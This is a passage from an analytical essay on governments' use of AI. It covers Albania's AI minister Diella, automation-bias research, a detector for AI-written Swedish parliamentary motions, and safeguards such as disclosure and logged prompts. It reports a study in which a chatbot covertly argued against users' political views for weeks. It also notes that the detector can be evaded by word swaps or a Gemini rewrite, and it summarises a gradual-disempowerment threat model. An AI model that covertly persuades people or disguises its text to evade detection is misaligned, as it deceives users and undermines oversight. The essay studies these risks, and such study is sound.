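The project's most serious trouble is the criminal investigation into AKSHI, the agency that built Diella. In December 2025 its leaders were put under house arrest in a case led by SPAK, Albania's special prosecution office against corruption and organised crime. 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, which relays a report by an international network of investigative journalists, describes suspicions of rigged tenders and cooperation with a criminal group. On Diella's first anniversary as minister, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that the agency was still under investigation. The accusations remain unproven.

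Diella's development is not among the suspect tenders, and the known facts of the case do not show that anyone created Diella to hide rigging in the others. The harshest verdict on the project, *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (Sula, 2026), calls Diella a smokescreen for a petty scheme to embezzle money, but an agency can build an honest chatbot while its managers rig other contracts.

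The suspicions about AKSHI weaken the argument for trusting Diella with tenders. AKSHI writes Diella's scripts and, if Brojka is right, will also buy the system that procurement officials use. Whoever controls those scripts could decide how the software weighs price against quality, or which missing document disqualifies a bidder, for every tender at once, whereas a corrupt evaluator has to falsify the marks one contract at a time. Rama may be right that nobody can bribe Diella, but a firm that wanted to cheat could approach the people who maintain the software instead. In the AKSHI case, human prosecutors brought the suspicions to light.

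## Does relying on AI mean giving up judgment?

Kristersson wanted a second opinion and Rama promised decisions, yet critics have accused both of handing their judgment to a machine. Tavares (2025), in *When Politicians Mistake AI Hype for Strategy*, named Sweden and Albania together and wrote that voters expect leaders to make judgment calls, "not outsource decisions to algorithms". Dignum's objection that nobody voted for ChatGPT points the same way. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

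1. Voters and parliaments entrust public office to people whom they can hold to account.
2. An official who relies on AI lets the system shape the decision.
3. The official cannot check the system's output well enough, or does not.
4. Nobody can hold an AI to account.

If all four premises are true, something that voters did not choose and cannot remove is exercising part of the official's judgment. The premise about checking matters most, because without it the other three describe a minister who takes advice and remains free to reject it.

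Hardly anyone disputes that public office should be held by accountable people, and Rama told the United Nations much the same. But governments already leave many decisions to unelected people, such as judges, and to fixed rules, such as pension formulas. A minister who lets a computer calculate pensions does not give up judgment, because parliament chose the formula and pensioners can dispute the result. This argument applies better to simple software than to a chatbot, which has no formula that citizens could look up.

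### Advisers have always shaped decisions

AI influences what some officials think. The research firm Penta Group surveyed 2,060 policymakers and senior staff in the US federal government, and 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. According to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026), this puts AI on a par with experts and web searches.

But a civil servant who picks three options for a briefing also shapes the decision before the minister reads it, and consultants sometimes write the whole strategy. Nearly all ministers have relied on help like this and still made decisions, so such help is not enough to take a decision away from a minister.

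The critics answer that a minister can question human advisers and dismiss them. A minister can do both with a chatbot too. But when asked about a doubtful figure, a civil servant can go back to the source, whereas a chatbot produces more text, which may be no more reliable than its first answer.

People may also question a chatbot less than they would a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against the participant's initial position. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. In pilot studies, many people described an AI's position as fixed, which made arguing with it seem pointless. A minister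 has more reason to argue about a tax than the participants had to argue about exercise. But a minister who sees no point in arguing with an AI loses a good way to test its advice, one that works even if the AI never changes its position.

A chatbot's answer can also depend on details that the official considers harmless. Marsh (2026) examined this risk in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated systems. Guidance sometimes tells officials to give a chatbot context, for example by naming the minister they are briefing. In AlgorithmWatch's tests, changing such a detail sometimes reversed the policy that the chatbot presented as "based on the best available evidence". Human advisers also tailor their advice to the minister, but they usually know they are doing it. An official who typed the name only for context may pass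 on the chatbot's answer as neutral evidence.

The critics also argue that because a few companies' models may now advise many governments, one slant could reach all of them at once. The slant would be hard to notice, because a prime minister who compared his plan with his neighbours' would find that they agreed. Kristersson's question "What have others done?" is less useful if the others did what the same chatbot suggested. The problem is not entirely new, since large consultancies also work for many governments, and nobody has yet measured whether it is happening with chatbots. It is still the best reason to treat a chatbot differently from other advisers.

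### Do officials check?

In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands on predictive algorithms, not chatbots. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Automation bias would lead people to follow the algorithm more readily than the expert, but participants did not do so in the first experiment, with 605 people, or the second, with 904.

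The second experiment did find *selective adherence*, or following advice when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either the algorithm or the expert, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither bias. It took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to investigate childcare benefits, and the researchers suggested that the scandal had made civil servants more alert.

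The worry about selective adherence applies readily to politics. A minister who accepts a chatbot's answer when it suits the party and ignores it otherwise is still using his own judgment, but badly, and he can now claim that an apparently neutral source agrees with him.

Officials can also catch errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied a child-abuse hotline in the United States whose staff saw a computer-generated risk score for each case. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The paper also cites earlier research in which complex tasks and time pressure made people rely too much on such systems, while having to answer to others reduced this tendency. A prime minister works under all three conditions, so we cannot tell from these findings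 whether he would rely too much on AI.

Staff can compare a risk score, which is a single number, with the case file, but a chatbot produces pages of fluent argument, often for someone who has no file. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) provides the closest evidence on this. About 208 public-sector staff registered for its field experiment. Participants chose a task involving either documents or data, completed a first test without AI, and were then randomly assigned to work with or without it. On document tasks, the AI group's answers scored 17% higher than those of the group without AI and took 34% less time. On data tasks, where the graders knew the correct answers, the AI group scored 12% lower.

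The data result supports the critics, since it suggests that some staff handed in mistakes they would have avoided on their own, while the documents result supports the defenders. But the experiment measured the quality of the work, not how carefully people checked it, and its participants were doing set tasks rather than governing. The OECD's *Future directions for BPA*, on behavioural research in public administration, lists automation bias and selective adherence as risks of the AI tools that civil servants already use, and calls for more studies.

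Many political questions have no correct answer to check against. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of people who ask chatbots subjective personal questions, notes that the line between appropriate use and overreliance is less clear for such questions. It analysed about 68,000 publicly available prompts and another 140,000 that 52 people donated, and found that this kind of use had grown over time and was more common among the young. For Kristersson's question about doing the opposite, a reasonable test is whether he could defend the decision in his own words without mentioning the chatbot.

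### The Swedish motions

The best evidence of how much elected politicians use chatbots comes from their own documents. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) examines motions (written proposals) from members of the Swedish parliament and written statements to the British parliament. The researchers work at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg and Edinburgh Napier University.

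To build a detector for AI-written Swedish, researchers took 1,400 motions from before autumn 2021, when politicians could hardly have used a chatbot. Google's Gemini summarised each motion and then, in a new session, wrote a full motion from the summary. This imitates a politician who gives a chatbot a few points and asks for a text. Because both motions in each pair covered the same subject, the detector had to rely on differences in style.

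The detector looks at single words and pairs of adjacent words. Each one starts with a weight:

*weight = (uses in AI texts − uses in human texts) ÷ (uses in AI texts + uses in human texts)*

A word that appears 30 times in the AI texts and 10 times in the human ones starts with a weight of (30 − 10) ÷ (30 + 10), or 0.5. With the numbers reversed, it starts at −0.5. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the detector's mistakes. To judge a new text, the program adds up the weights of everything in it, plus a constant, and labels the text as AI-written if the total is zero or more.

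No single word determines the detector's result. One AI-written paragraph in the English test set scored about 13.6. Replacing "United Kingdom" with "UK", which human writers prefer, lowered the score to 8.8, and swapping several more words lowered it to 2.94, still on the AI side. Gemini rewrote the paragraph to score just below zero, on the human side, but made it much shorter. Someone determined to cheat could therefore evade the detector, and it may miss some AI text.

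The detector correctly classified 97.2% of Swedish paragraphs it had not seen in training, but it mistook 4.3% of the human-written ones for AI. That is too many false alarms when a motion has a dozen paragraphs and one is enough to flag it. The researchers therefore ignored short paragraphs and counted only scores at least 7 points from zero. They also tested each motion as a whole.

| Parliamentary year | Whole motion flagged | At least one paragraph flagged |
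|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| 2022–23 | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| 2023–24 | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| 2024–25 | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| 2025–26 | 6.5% | 9.4% |

The first row shows the false alarm rate, because that parliamentary year ended before ChatGPT came out. If the rate has stayed at about 1%, more than 8% of the latest motions contain a paragraph that a chatbot wrote or heavily edited. But the rate may have risen, since people who read chatbots' prose every day could start to write like them. The figures leave out motions of fewer than 2,000 characters, so "nearly one in ten" refers only to the longer ones. Realtid's *Politiker mörkar sin användning av AI* (2026), a report from the news agency TT, puts the latest total at about 300 motions and reports no major differences between the parties.

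None of the texts disclosed any use of AI. Mattias Wahde, one of the researchers, told TT that this was more remarkable than the growing use of AI. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, a worldwide organisation of parliaments, recommends labelling AI-assisted documents with the tool and its version, but its guidelines are not binding.

The study provides strong evidence that AI shapes what politicians produce, but little about whether they check it. As Minerva Suvanto told TT, the detector cannot show whether a politician used AI for the whole text or just to go over the grammar. A member who worked out a proposal, had a chatbot write it up and corrected every line could be flagged just like one who never read it. In either case, an aide may have done the typing. But politicians' silence about using AI weakens their defence, because they are asking voters to trust them to check AI text that voters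 do not know about.

### Can a chatbot change an official's mind?

Even a careful reader might miss a slant that a chatbot spreads over hundreds of conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested the effect of such a slant on 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. A third also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

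After eight weeks, the covert arguments had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) also found AI highly persuasive in direct conversation. But Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot cannot force anyone to have such a conversation, and conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy.

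This is good news about the public, but it may not apply to officials. A covert chatbot can argue only when its subject comes up, and most people have little reason to discuss economic policy with one, while a finance ministry official might do so every day. A politician who asks for the opposing case, as Kristersson says he does, is also choosing something close to the open conversation. But officials usually know more about the policy, have colleagues who will object, and must defend a change of position in public.

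A large shift isn't necessarily bad, either. A second opinion is only useful if it can change your mind. The shift should be judged by whether the argument behind it was sound, which its size doesn't show.

### Who answers for the decision

Defenders of AI in government argue that a person can be held to account for what a machine does, even if the machine itself cannot. Ministers already answer for mistakes by officials they have never met, and Rama is likewise responsible for Diella.

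The critics respond that someone who signs without real review becomes a figurehead. Suppose software recommends decisions in 200 cases a day and one official must approve them all. That leaves about two minutes for each case. If a decision goes wrong, the government can discipline the official and a citizen knows whom to blame, but nobody exercised much judgment. Suvanto and colleagues cite a similar warning that even limited AI support in courts can reduce human oversight to rubber-stamping.

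Both sides are partly right, but the dispute about accountability depends on whether anyone really checks the software's advice. Liability gives an official a reason to check, and research on automation bias suggests that this helps. But liability cannot give the official the time, knowledge or authority to say no. An official with all three is taking advice, and it hardly matters that the software cannot be punished. Naming someone to blame does not repair a decision made by an official who has none of them.

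### When sensible steps add up

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or a hostile machine, even if every individual decision looked reasonable. Governments have had to pay attention to people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of this work, that need shrinks, and competition puts any country or company that holds back at a disadvantage. The paper argues that the loss of influence could eventually amount to an existential catastrophe.

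A ministry might start by using AI to summarise letters from the public, then to draft briefings, and later to rank options. Each step saves time, the minister can still refuse the advice, and someone reviewing any single decision would find nothing wrong. But after ten years, few of the staff may remember how to do the work themselves, and a minister who refused the AI's advice would have nothing to replace it with.

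*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios like these for assuming, openly or implicitly, that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. AI development needs investors, electricity, chip factories and a public that tolerates it, and people who are losing their jobs and influence can vote, strike or demand regulation. A society in that much trouble might not keep improving AI at the expected pace.

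Sweden's block on ChatGPT and Claude shows that governments can reverse a step that looked sensible. But the approved replacement, Copilot, is also AI, so the government may remain dependent on AI under a better contract. The disempowerment argument is a forecast, and neither Sweden's experience nor Albania's is evidence that it has come true. The forecast still gives ministries a practical reason to keep staff who can do the work without AI.

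### What safeguards would fix

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard, and it would end the silence about AI use in the Swedish motions. But if every text that had been through a grammar checker carried a label, the label would soon mean nothing. AlgorithmWatch's *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* proposes guidelines with a better boundary. They apply when a chatbot's choice of material, framing or emphasis might influence a decision. Even a well-chosen label shows only that someone used AI. Enforcing the rule with a detector alone would be risky, because a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 30 of the roughly 3,200 longer motions in a year.

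Logged prompts reveal more, because an auditor could see whether an official had named the minister and could run the question again without the name to see if the answer changed. But, like Peter Kyle's prompts, a log cannot show what the official did next, and it misses anything typed on a private phone. When AlgorithmWatch asked one digital minister's ministry about his use of chatbots, the ministry replied that he did not use them "in his capacity as Digital Minister", which does not rule out his using them in other capacities. Critics of secrecy also tend to overlook that a prime minister who expects to read his prompts in a newspaper may stop asking whether his own policy is wrong, which was the most useful question he had. The archive would also be valuable to Ohlsson's foreign analyst.

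Requiring written reasons addresses the problem of checking more directly, because an official who must explain why a recommendation is right has to understand it first. Requiring reasons for each recommendation separately helps, since most commercial AI writing tools let users accept everything at once, according to *Think Before You Accept* (2026). But a chatbot can also write plausible reasons. Officials would find it harder to fake understanding when questioned in parliament or at a hearing, because they have to answer follow-up questions.

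A right of appeal helps the people a decision affects. A firm that loses a tender knows its own bid and has a strong reason to look for mistakes, so an appeal can provide the careful reading that the first review lacked. Appeals do little about advice on general policy, since a voter who dislikes the prime minister's change of mind usually has to wait for the next election. They are also much less useful if the official who hears them consults the same system that made the recommendation.
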